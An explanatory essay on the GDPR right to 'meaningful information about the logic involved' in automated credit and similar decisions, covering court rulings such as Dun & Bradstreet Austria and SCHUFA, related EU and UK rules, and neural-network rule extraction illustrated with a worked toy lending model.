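# Giving people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in machine-learning decisions

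## What is a machine-learning decision, and what can be asked about it?

A machine-learning decision is a decision about a person that rests on the output of a model: a function that a computer has fitted to records of past cases, and that turns facts about a new person into a score or a class. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay a loan. Other organisations use them to sort job applications, to pick out tax returns that may be fraudulent, or to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In the European Union the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people rights over some of these decisions, among them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which the law calls the controller, owes this information to the decision subject, meaning the person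 the decision is about. (The law's own term is "data subject".)

The "logic" of older software is easy to identify. If a programmer has written "refuse anyone with more than two missed payments", that rule is the logic, and the controller can state it. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), a legal and technical study of explanation rights, Edwards and Veale contrast such rule-based systems with machine learning, where training produces a model with "implicit, rather than explicit, logics". What a controller can tell people about an implicit logic depends a good deal on how the model was developed.

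### How a record becomes a decision

Training a credit model starts with a table of former customers. Each row is a person, and each column but the last is a feature, which is an input to the model, such as income or the number of missed payments. The last column records whether the person repaid. The developers choose a general form for the function that turns features into a score, and leave its numbers, called weights, to be set by training. A training program then scores the former customers, compares the scores with what happened, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. The developers keep some rows out of training and test the finished model on them, because a lender needs a model that also works on new customers.

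Nobody supplies a reason at any point in this process. The weights have their values only because those values reduced the error. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, point out that standard methods of this kind search for correlations that will hold up on new cases, not for causes. A postcode can acquire a large weight without anybody knowing why people who live there repay less often. The developers don't need to know either, because, as Edwards and Veale observe, they assess and improve a model by measuring its behaviour from outside and rarely by examining its internal workings. They also expect it to make mistakes. A model that was right on 90% of the test cases will be wrong on at least one new case in ten, and usually more, because the world changes after the data is collected.

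A model produces an estimate, which somebody must then turn into a decision. Lenders usually do this with a threshold, approving applicants who score at or above it and refusing the rest. The lender chooses the threshold, and that choice need not depend on how the model was trained. Goodman and Flaxman used a simulation to show how this step can produce unequal outcomes. They generated samples of 500 white and non-white loan applicants, all with the same 95% chance of repaying, and fitted an ordinary statistical model to them. Their imaginary lender was cautious and made a loan only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval around the applicant's estimated chance of repayment was above 90%. All the white applicants got loans. The non-white applicants got none whenever they made up less than 30% of the population, because fewer examples meant a wider interval. Listing the model's features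 would not have explained those refusals, which resulted from the lender's treatment of uncertainty combined with the small number of non-white applicants in the sample.

### A model small enough to work by hand

Consider a lender whose model has only three features. Let I be the applicant's monthly income in thousands of euros, M the number of missed payments in the past two years, and Y the number of years at the current address. The model is a neural network with two hidden units, which are intermediate calculations standing between the features and the score. Each hidden unit adds and subtracts weighted features and passes the result on if it is positive; otherwise it passes on zero. The notation for this is max(0, ·). The first unit computes max(0, I − M) and the second max(0, Y − 2M). The network doubles the first result and adds the second:

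score = 2·max(0, I − M) + max(0, Y − 2M)

The lender approves a score of 6 or more.

The first applicant earns €3,000 a month, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for three years, so I = 3, M = 1 and Y = 3. The first unit gives 3 − 1 = 2, which the network doubles to 4. The second gives 3 − 2 = 1. Her score is 4 + 1 = 5, one point short, and the lender refuses her.

That line of arithmetic is the entire model, yet it contains no reason for the refusal. A reader could interpret the first unit as something like spare income and the second as something like a settled life, with missed payments counting against both, but training would have arrived at the same weights without those labels. Nothing in the formula explains why a missed payment should cancel two years at an address. Even the simple summary "each year at your address is worth a point" is true only for some applicants.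 It holds for the first applicant, but for somebody with one missed payment and one year at the address, the second unit gives zero, and it still gives zero after another year.

Real models are harder to understand because they have far more weights and their features may not correspond to anything with a name. According to Edwards and Veale, LinkedIn claimed to hold over 100,000 variables on every user. Many such variables are traces of behaviour, like how long someone takes to click. Goodman and Flaxman describe three obstacles to understanding, which they take from the sociologist Jenna Burrell. Companies conceal their procedures, most people could not read the code if they had it, and the mathematics of a model with very many dimensions does not match the way people reason. A legal duty to disclose deals with the concealment, and a duty to use plain language partly addresses the inability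 to read code, but the mismatch would remain even for an expert with full access.

Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), stress that although chance may play a part in training, the finished model will normally return the same output for the same input. The first applicant will score 5 however many times the lender runs her record. This consistency mattered in the argument over what the law requires.

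### The phrase in the law

The wording goes back to the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995. Article 12(a) entitled every person to obtain from the controller "knowledge of the logic involved in any automatic processing" of their data, at least where the processing led to a decision covered by Article 15(1). Those decisions had legal or other significant effects and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as creditworthiness. Under recital 41, the purpose was to let people verify the accuracy of their data and the lawfulness of the processing. The recital also protects trade secrets and intellectual property, but not so far that a person can be refused all information.

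This had little effect for two decades. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi found in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that the member states had never agreed on what "logic involved" required a controller to disclose, and that courts had hardly tested it. Legislators adopted the GDPR in 2016. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe it in *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2019) as an extension and refinement of the Directive. Unlike the Directive, which worked through national legislation, the GDPR is itself law in every member state.

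The GDPR replaced "knowledge of the logic" with "meaningful information about the logic involved", and also requires the controller to explain the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) oblige the controller to provide this information without being asked, the first when it collects data from the person directly and the second when the data come from elsewhere. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for it. All three refer to Article 22, which succeeded Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive and restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows such decisions where a contract makes them necessary, where legislation authorises them, or with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, put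 her point of view and contest the decision. Edwards and Veale warn that the word "solely" narrows this restriction considerably, since many of the systems that affect people's lives most only advise a human official.

The phrase "explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, and recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. This led to a dispute, from 2016 to 2018, over whether the law gives people a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman had written in a short paper for a technical audience that the law would "effectively create a 'right to explanation'", though they softened "will" to "may" in the abstract of the later journal version. Wachter and colleagues denied that the law created such a right. They noted that the European Parliament had proposed putting an explanation of the decision into the binding text, but the proposal was dropped during negotiations.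 In their view, Articles 13 to 15 gave people only a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general, not about why it produced a particular result. They argued this partly from timing, since a controller must give notice when it collects the data and cannot explain a decision it has not yet made. Selbst and Powles replied that a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They proposed a functional test, under which the information must let the person do something, such as work out whether she has a discrimination claim. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé, also in 2017, defended a right to "legibility". The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the matter in 2025.

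The small lender example supports Selbst and Powles on the narrower point about timing. Because the lender's model is deterministic, a full account of how it works covers every decision it will make, and the first applicant could have computed her 5 before she applied. Wachter and colleagues allow for this where the model is simple and the controller discloses all of it. The argument is also logically sound for a large network, but it is much less helpful in practice because nobody can work through millions of weights by hand. Selbst and Powles concede that many systems of the time could not be explained at either level.

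### Explaining the model, explaining the case

Edwards and Veale took a different route into the problem and asked what kinds of information a controller could produce at all. They sort the possibilities by subject. A model-centric explanation is about the model as a whole and is the same for everyone. A subject-centric explanation is about how the model treats one person's record and the records close to it. (How the controller obtains either one, by taking the model apart or by querying it from outside, is a separate matter.)

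They list five kinds of model-centric information. Setup information covers the intentions behind the model and the type of model the developers chose. For the small lender, this is a two-unit neural network meant to predict repayment. Training metadata describes the past customers in the data and where their records came from. Performance metrics report how well the model predicts unseen cases, preferably with separate figures for important groups. Estimated global logics are simplified accounts of how inputs become outputs, such as a ranking of the features by importance or a set of extracted rules. Process information covers how the developers tested the model and screened it for undesirable properties. The estimated logics are incomplete by definition, because if they reproduced the model exactly, the lender could use them instead of the model. The three-feature network is a rare exception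 because its exact formula fits on one line.

The case for looking at one person at a time comes from what computer scientists call the curse of dimensionality. If every feature can take ten values, three features allow a thousand different records, and twenty features allow a hundred billion billion. No description of the whole can be both short and accurate, though a description of one small region sometimes can. Edwards and Veale distinguish four types, each of which answers a question the person might put:

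- Sensitivity-based: what change in my data would have led to a different result? For the first applicant, a fourth year at her address would do. The second unit would give 4 − 2 = 2, her score would be 6, and the lender would approve.
- Case-based: which of the people in the training data are most like me?
- Demographic-based: what are the people like who received the same treatment as I did?
- Performance-based: how confident is the model about me, and does it get people like me wrong more often than average?

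Which of these is useful depends on what the applicant wants. Suppose she suspects an error, and the missed payment belongs to someone else with a similar name. With M = 0, both units give 3, so her score is 2·3 + 3 = 9 and she easily clears the threshold. A sensitivity-based explanation would show her that this entry alone changes the result, so she would know to check it first. To establish that the entry is false, however, she needs a copy of the data, which Article 15 also gives her, and her own bank statements.

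If she accepts the data but wants to contest the decision, comparisons help more. A case-based explanation might identify a former customer much like her who repaid in full, provided the lender can describe that customer without disclosing a stranger's finances. A demographic-based explanation might show that most people with her result live in one district or belong to one ethnic group. That could be the start of a discrimination claim even if ethnicity is not among the features, because, as Goodman and Flaxman note, a postcode can carry the same information. A performance-based explanation helps her less. A high error rate for people like her gives the lender a reason to have a person review the decision, but it does not show whether her refusal was one of the errors.

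A sensitivity-based explanation is the obvious choice for an applicant who mainly wants a better result next time. It works well for the first applicant, who needs only to wait a year, but it is not always enough. Edwards and Veale draw a decision boundary over two features and mark two refused people on the plot. One could cross the boundary by increasing a single feature. The other is in a small pocket of refusals and could get out by moving in almost any direction, up or down on either feature. Edwards and Veale suggest that this second person is unlikely to be satisfied with directions out and will want to know why the model has such a pocket.

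This question is about whether the system is sound, and a subject-centric explanation answers it poorly. Even a good explanation of one refusal from the lender contains almost nothing about how often the model is wrong, whose records it learned from, or whether anyone checked it for bias. That information comes from performance metrics, training metadata and process information. Edwards and Veale add that subject-centric explanations are less suited to showing procedural regularity, meaning that the controller applies the same procedure to everybody. A regulator or a consumer group would probably start with the model-centric material, and many applicants would never ask for it.

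Some people don't want an explanation of an algorithm's decision. Edwards and Veale give the example of Mario Costeja González, whose case against Google established the "right to be forgotten" in 2014. He wanted an old newspaper notice about a debt he had long since repaid to stop appearing at the top of searches for his name, and apparently had no interest in why the search algorithm put it there. Explanations are more promising for credit decisions. Even Edwards and Veale, whose subtitle calls a right to an explanation "probably not the remedy you are looking for", accept that an explanation may help to overturn a machine's refusal of a loan.

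## What must the explanation contain under European law?

The leading answer is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025. It settled a long-running argument by confirming that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, and it partly described what a controller's explanation must contain. The case arose when a mobile telephone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference company, had rated her too poor a risk in an automated credit assessment.

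### The ten-euro contract

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company, finding that nobody could understand from this how her score had come about. The company still told her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, so CK took the council to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

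The Vienna court noticed something stranger than a thin explanation. The information that CK had received, including a score, showed her to have very good credit standing, yet the profiling behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation was possibly false, and CK had no way of finding out. The court therefore appointed an expert to say what the company would have to disclose at a minimum. The Court of Justice reproduces the expert's list:

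- the personal data that the company processed to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company gave CK on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in one age band gets the same points.

The company would also have to give CK a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check all this. The small lender in the previous section would similarly have to supply the applicant's record (I = 3, M = 1, Y = 3), the one-line formula, the 4 and the 1 that make up her score of 5, and a year's worth of other scores. The applicant could then redo the sum and see whether the lender had used the same formula for others.

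### The procedure "actually applied"

The Court of Justice started from the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which varies between languages, and did not adopt the expert's list. The Dutch word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful", the Romanian to "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish words stress importance. The Court treated these senses as complementary. For "logic", the Czech text uses a word that translates as "procedure" and the Polish text one that translates as "principles". The Court included both in its definition.

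The Court gave more weight to the purpose of the right than to its wording. It said people have the right mainly so that they can put their point of view and contest the decision under Article 22(3), which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. This is close to the functional test Selbst and Powles had proposed in 2017. The Court also relied on Recital 71, whose non-binding status had been a main argument against a right to explanation. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives a "genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. Wachter and colleagues had accepted only a right to an explanation of how the mechanism works in general.

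Under the standard in paragraphs 58 to 61, the controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this test. The complexity of the system does not relieve the controller of the duty to explain.

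So the small lender could not safely send the applicant only its formula. The formula is one line long, but most people have never seen the notation max(0, ·), and a judge might well call it complex.

Paragraph 62 is the nearest thing to a recipe. For profiling like CK's, the Court wrote, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The small lender could do this in one sentence: it would have approved the applicant if she had earned €500 more a month, lived a year longer at her address, or missed no payment. Each of these changes takes her from 5 to at least 6. (How to find such changes in a large model is a separate problem.)

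That sentence is true and easy to follow, but it probably does not describe a procedure. Suppose a second lender uses the plain formula 2I − 4M + Y, with no hidden units, and the same threshold of 6. The applicant again scores 5, and all three changes again get her approved, with the same new scores. The two lenders would send her identical explanations, even though they would decide differently on somebody who earns €4,000, has missed one payment and has just moved in. The small lender's network gives this person 6 and approves, while the plain formula gives 4 and refuses. A statement of variations can therefore be accurate about one record without showing which procedure the controller applied. The Court's wording is also permissive ("could, inter alia, find") and leaves the assessment to the national judge. Controllers would be unwise to rely on paragraph 62 to guarantee that one such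 sentence is always enough.

The Court of Justice then dealt with the good score and the refusal. Checking that personal data are correct falls under the general right of access at the start of Article 15(1), not under the right to information about the logic. If Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the profile it made for the operator, CK could demand it as her personal data. If the actual profiling differed from the result the company had shown her, the company had to explain the difference as part of the "logic involved".

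CK did not get a general right to verify the explanation for herself. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be broad enough to let her do so, warning that controllers could otherwise provide incorrect information. The Court of Justice answered by repeating that the controller must give a concise and intelligible account of the procedure it actually used. A controller that gives a plausible but false explanation is acting unlawfully, but the person it misleads may never find out.

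### Trade secrets

A credit bureau would like to keep secret much of what a suspicious applicant would want to see. Under the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible in the relevant trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and has a holder who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily meet these conditions. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret.

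The Court of Justice ruled that a member state may not do this, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Disclosure can be full or partial, but the applicant cannot be refused all information, a limit already stated in Recital 63 of the GDPR.

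In practice, controllers no longer judge their own claims to secrecy. An official or a judge sees the formula even if the applicant never does, and could discover that "equal weighting" was untrue. This partly addresses the Vienna court's worry, but only for people who are prepared to complain, and only if the authority has staff who can understand a model. The ruling covers material that a controller discloses or withholds, but it doesn't address how much of a model an outsider could reconstruct from many explanations that are each harmless alone.

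### Which decisions count

All this applies only to decisions under Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Credit scoring seemed to fall outside that definition because the bureau that automatically calculates the score doesn't decide on the loan, and the bank that does may involve an employee. In any case, the bank doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score.

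The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a case about Germany's dominant credit bureau. SCHUFA's score is a percentage, which LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, explained as the rate at which the members of the person's group, taken together, meet their obligations. The Court of Justice held that producing such a score can itself be the automated decision. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, summarises the test as whether the score largely guides what the third party does and so significantly affects the person. When that test is met, the bureau owes the explanation, which makes sense because the bureau is the party able to give it.

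The applicant in that case had asked for a loan of €5,000 in July 2018. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that SCHUFA had no negative entry about the applicant but sent the lender, TeamBank, a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". TeamBank refused the loan. The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled on 19 November 2025, after the case returned from Luxembourg. It held that SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on this score, state how changes to individual data would alter it, and explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk. SCHUFA does not have to disclose its formula, its coefficients or the make-up of its comparison groups. The court therefore required a ranking in addition to the variations described in paragraph 62.

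### The German and Austrian courts on proof

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, took up the question on 21 October 2026 in four parallel cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a lawyer's analysis of the lead case, reports that the claimant had received a letter in October 2023 with a table of all his scores that SCHUFA had sent to its customers in the past year, each with ratings for several types of data. His estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% on enquiries from the same bank, and the letter did not explain why.

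The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to state the weighting of the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and to explain the score's "informative value". The Bundesgerichtshof set this order aside and sent all four cases back to Dresden. It found both phrases too vague, but its main objection was that the Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had ever harmed the claimants. According to the Bundesgerichtshof, a score significantly affects a person only if a third party relies on it heavily in deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. SCHUFA says that it calculates its "base score" only to inform the person concerned and doesn't send it to businesses. If Dresden finds that this is true, SCHUFA need not explain the base score, even though it is the only score produced for that person to see.

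The court then made the harm much easier to prove. According to Pfitzer, the claimant has to show that the bureau sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision about a contract followed within a short time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive unless the bureau casts doubt on this. The Bundesgerichtshof based this on the EU principle of effectiveness, which requires that people can enforce their EU rights in practice, and departed from stricter rulings by six higher regional courts. Three weeks earlier, the legal scholar Ruth Janal had written about the German case law under the title "the principle of ineffectiveness" (Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*). SCHUFA's side could also point out that German banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the judges said this duty does not show how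 much a score counts in practice.

Where the right exists, SCHUFA's letters were inadequate. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) lists the types into which the bureau sorts its data: general data such as date of birth and number of addresses, past defaults, credit activity in the last year, use of credit, length of credit history, and sometimes address data. A rating between "++" and "– –" for each type is not enough. SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind each rating, how it weighs the types against one another, and obvious puzzles such as widely differing scores for one person. It cannot refuse just by making a general claim that this would reveal a trade secret. This is a considerable shift, because in 2014 another panel of the same court protected the weighting as a secret.

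Pfitzer reports that, according to the Bundesgerichtshof, the GDPR does not entitle people to information about a score's informative value or the scientific soundness of the scoring model. The right therefore excludes what Edwards and Veale call performance metrics. An applicant can learn how the bureau arrived at her score without learning how often similar scores turn out wrong.

Austria sets the same threshold. In April 2021 a man asked a credit bureau for access to the data it held on him. Two years earlier, a mail-order company had looked up his score there. The company used such scores to decide whether customers could pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal. A lower court thought that possibility was sufficient. On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof ruled that it was not and annulled the decision, because the lower court had not established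 that anybody had made a specific decision about this man based on the score, or what effect it had on him.

The Austrian judges did not mention a presumption like the German one, which the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026, in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*) calls the lightning-and-thunder rule because SCHUFA sends a score and the contract falls through soon afterwards. Such a presumption would in any case help only people who know they were refused. Someone shopping online may simply not see an option to pay by invoice, and so may not realise that they were refused it.

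Hubrig welcomes the easier proof but objects to the threshold, which in her view turns a right of informational self-determination into a tool for limiting damage after the event. The courts could reasonably reply that the Court of Justice itself tied the explanation mainly to contesting a decision, and without a decision there is nothing to contest. Still, the text gives her objection some support. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words to require controllers to give this information when they collect the data or soon after, normally before they have refused anyone anything. Article 15(1)(h) also grants the information "at least" in cases under Article 22, which suggests that the right is not limited to those cases.

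### A fine of €825 million

The case with the largest sum at stake concerns taxi drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice of 8 October 2026, summarises a decision by the Dutch data protection authority, which oversees Uber because the company's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The authority investigated after complaints from 171 French drivers. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently closed some accounts when the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked.

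The authority fined Uber €824,990,000 both for making prohibited automated decisions and for not giving drivers enough information about them, which breached Article 13. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. A good explanation would not have made the automatic blocking lawful, so the fine can't be treated as the penalty for a poor explanation alone. But a driver who doesn't know that software blocked him is unlikely to ask for a human review, so the lack of information made the decisions harder to challenge.

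### Newer rules beside the GDPR

Two other EU laws also entitle people to explanations. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its version of Article 22.

| Rule | Which decisions | What the person can ask for | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | The controller, which can be a credit bureau |
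| Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing; a review | The creditor |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most high-risk AI systems, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The organisation using the system |
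| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, human intervention, and a chance to respond and contest | The controller |

The Consumer Credit Directive is probably the most useful of these for borrowers because it does not contain the word "solely", so the right still applies when a loan officer looks over the file and signs it. The creditor must provide the explanation, so a refused applicant does not need to find out which bureau supplied the score, though a bank that bought the score may struggle to explain it. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026) notes that the rules apply from 20 November 2026 and cover "buy now, pay later" offers.

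Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It requires an explanation of the decision as a whole and the system's role in it, so it requires somewhat less detail about how the model works internally than the Court of Justice does. It applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. Credit scoring will count as a high-risk use from December 2027, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026). It is less clear whether Article 86 also applies only from that date, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the requirements for high-risk systems.

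UK law restricts fewer automated decisions than EU law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the general restriction on solely automated decisions now applies only to those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A controller may make solely automated decisions using other data if it provides the safeguards in the table. UK courts may consider the CK judgment but are not bound by it.

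Within the EU, Article 22 may change too. The European Commission proposed rewriting the rules on automated decisions in November 2025, and PPC Land expected the legislative process to take years. There is no sign that it has finished. On 26 November 2026 the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities was still applying the article with its original ban and three exceptions (Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026)). It was commenting on a new German provision, in force since 20 November, that permits some automated scoring under the exception for decisions authorised by national law. Such scoring is still automated decision-making, so the duty to explain it should still apply. The Bundesgerichtshof has held that the right to an explanation does not depend on whether the decision was lawful.

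### What the law asks of a method

Taken together, the judgments set four requirements for tools that produce these explanations. An explanation must accurately describe the process the controller actually applied, and a layperson must be able to understand it. It must also concern the affected person's own data and result, and she must be able to use it to contest the decision.

"Equal weighting" is a good test of the first demand because it sounds plausible. Suppose the small lender told its applicant that her three features had counted equally. In fact, one fewer missed payment would raise her score by 4, another €1,000 a month would add 2, and another year at her address would add 1. The summary is easy to understand, but it is wrong. Giving her the formula instead would be accurate, but most applicants couldn't use it. The lender can be both accurate and understandable in a few careful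 sentences because its network has only two hidden units. With thousands of units, a short description has to leave almost everything out, and somebody has to show that it still describes the procedure "actually applied" rather than just an account that fits the result.

No court in these cases has had to decide how closely an explanation must match the system it describes. The judgments concern scores built from factors, intervals and comparison groups, where a bureau knows its own weightings but would prefer not to disclose them. The developers of a large neural network could disclose every weight and still not know how to explain a decision to the person affected. The law makes no allowance for this. If complexity is no excuse, a lender that uses such a network must still provide an intelligible explanation, and the most direct way to try is to translate the network into rules like those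 a programmer might have written.

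## Can the knowledge in a neural network be written out as rules?

The knowledge in a very small neural network can be written out completely as rules. For a larger network, the rules usually imitate it only most of the time, and a closer imitation generally needs more rules. Researchers have worked on this problem, called rule extraction, since the late 1980s. *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) compared the methods developed by then, and later work adopted much of its vocabulary.

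*Understanding the data*, an overview of the field from Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, lists the survey's yardsticks. One is the expressive power of the rules, meaning what kinds of statement they allow. Another is their quality, which has four parts:

- accuracy: how often the rules classify new cases correctly;
- fidelity: how often the rules give the same output as the network;
- consistency: whether the rules classify new cases the same way if the developers train the network again and repeat the extraction;
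- comprehensibility: how easily a person can follow the rules, which researchers usually estimate by counting rules and conditions.

Where the network is wrong, a rule can't be both accurate and faithful to it. Suppose a lender's network refuses somebody who would have repaid. A rule that approves him is more accurate than the network but less faithful to it. An engineer might well prefer that rule, but a controller answering a request under the GDPR can't offer it as the explanation, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", including its mistakes.

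Methods are also classified by translucency, or how far they look inside the network. A decompositional method explains the network from its weights and units. A pedagogical method feeds records into the network and fits rules to the outputs, without examining its internal workings. Eclectic methods use some knowledge of those workings to guide the fitting. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *The truth will come to light*, extended the scheme to more types of network and explanation. They also called for a consistent theory of a field that had until recently been a "disparate collection of empirical results".

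### Taking the small lender's network apart

The small lender's network yields to a decompositional method without any approximation. Each hidden unit is either active, passing on a positive number, or inactive, passing on zero. Once we know which units are active, the max(0, ·) disappears from the formula and only ordinary algebra remains. With both active, the score is 2(I − M) + (Y − 2M), which simplifies to 2I + Y − 4M. There are four combinations in all:

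| Active units | Score | The lender approves if |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2I + Y − 4M | 2I + Y − 4M ≥ 6 |
| First only | 2I − 2M | I − M ≥ 3 |
| Second only | Y − 2M | Y − 2M ≥ 6 |
| Neither | 0 | Never |

These rules match the network on every possible record. The first applicant (I = 3, M = 1, Y = 3) falls in the top row, where 6 + 3 − 4 = 5. Someone who earns €4,000, has missed one payment and has just moved in falls in the second row, and passes because 4 − 1 = 3.

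They are still formulas, which most applicants would not find helpful. We can write a plainer version if we consider only whole numbers: incomes from €1,000 to €4,000 in steps of €1,000, one to four years at the address, and either no missed payment or one. The following table covers all 32 combinations by giving the time at the address that an applicant needs for each income and payment record.

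| Monthly income | No missed payment | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 4 years | Refused |
| €2,000 | 2 years | Refused |
| €3,000 | Any | 4 years |
| €4,000 | Any | Any |

Most people could read this table, find their own cell and see what would change the result. The table also matches the network on all 32 cases. But a table needs a cell for nearly every combination of features, which makes it unworkable for a model with twenty features, and methods for larger networks have to leave things out.

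### M-of-N: rules from the weights

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin developed the best-known decompositional algorithm in the early 1990s, starting from an older approach they call SUBSET. A unit in their networks switches on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than a threshold, known as the bias. SUBSET searches for combinations of inputs that are sure to exceed this threshold and turns each into a rule of the form "if A and C, then Z". Seven inputs give 128 combinations, and each further input doubles the number, so practical versions have to cut the search short.

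Towell and Shavlik noticed that the resulting rules often repeated a pattern. Three rules such as "A and C", "A and F" and "C and F" amount to "at least two of A, C and F". They therefore wrote an algorithm that looks for such M-of-N rules directly. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik demonstrate it on a unit Z with seven inputs and a bias of 10.9:

1. Group inputs with similar weights. A, C and F have weights of about 6, while B, D, E and G have weights of about 1.
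2. Replace each weight with its group's average, here 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Remove any group that can never make a difference. One large input plus all four small ones gives 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is below the bias. Two large inputs give 12.2, which exceeds it without help. The small inputs are therefore irrelevant.
4. Retrain the biases with the weights held fixed, to repair any damage from the averaging. This unit does not need it.
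5. Write the unit as a rule: Z is on if 6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, C and F exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify: Z is on if at least two of A, C and F are true.

A single M-of-N rule such as "five of these ten" can replace 252 separate rules. The form suits some problems much better than others. One of the artificial tests in Towell and Shavlik (1993), *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, was to learn the concept "exactly two of six conditions hold". Expressing it takes 15 ordinary if-then rules of six conditions each, but only one M-of-N rule: at least two conditions hold, and it is not the case that at least three do. Whenever the algorithm learned this concept, it extracted the correct rule.

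The real tests came from molecular biology: recognising promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, and splice junctions, where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out. Towell and Shavlik found that the M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 99% of promoter examples and 93% of splice-junction examples. SUBSET's rules agreed on only 87% and 86%, even though there were 322 of them for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. There were nine M-of-N rules for promoters, extracted from a network with 3,000 connections.

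These figures slightly overstate how well the rules match the networks, since they come from examples on which the networks had been trained. A more serious problem is that agreement was much lower on examples the network got wrong, where the M-of-N rules gave the network's answer only 31% of the time for splice junctions and 10% for promoters. These percentages are rough because the networks made few mistakes, but a plausible explanation is that averaging and pruning remove small weights, which often push a network into an odd answer. This would also explain why the rules sometimes classified new cases better than the network they came from. That is useful to a biologist studying promoters, but an applicant who suspects that a network got her case wrong may receive rules that describe what the network should have done instead of what it did.

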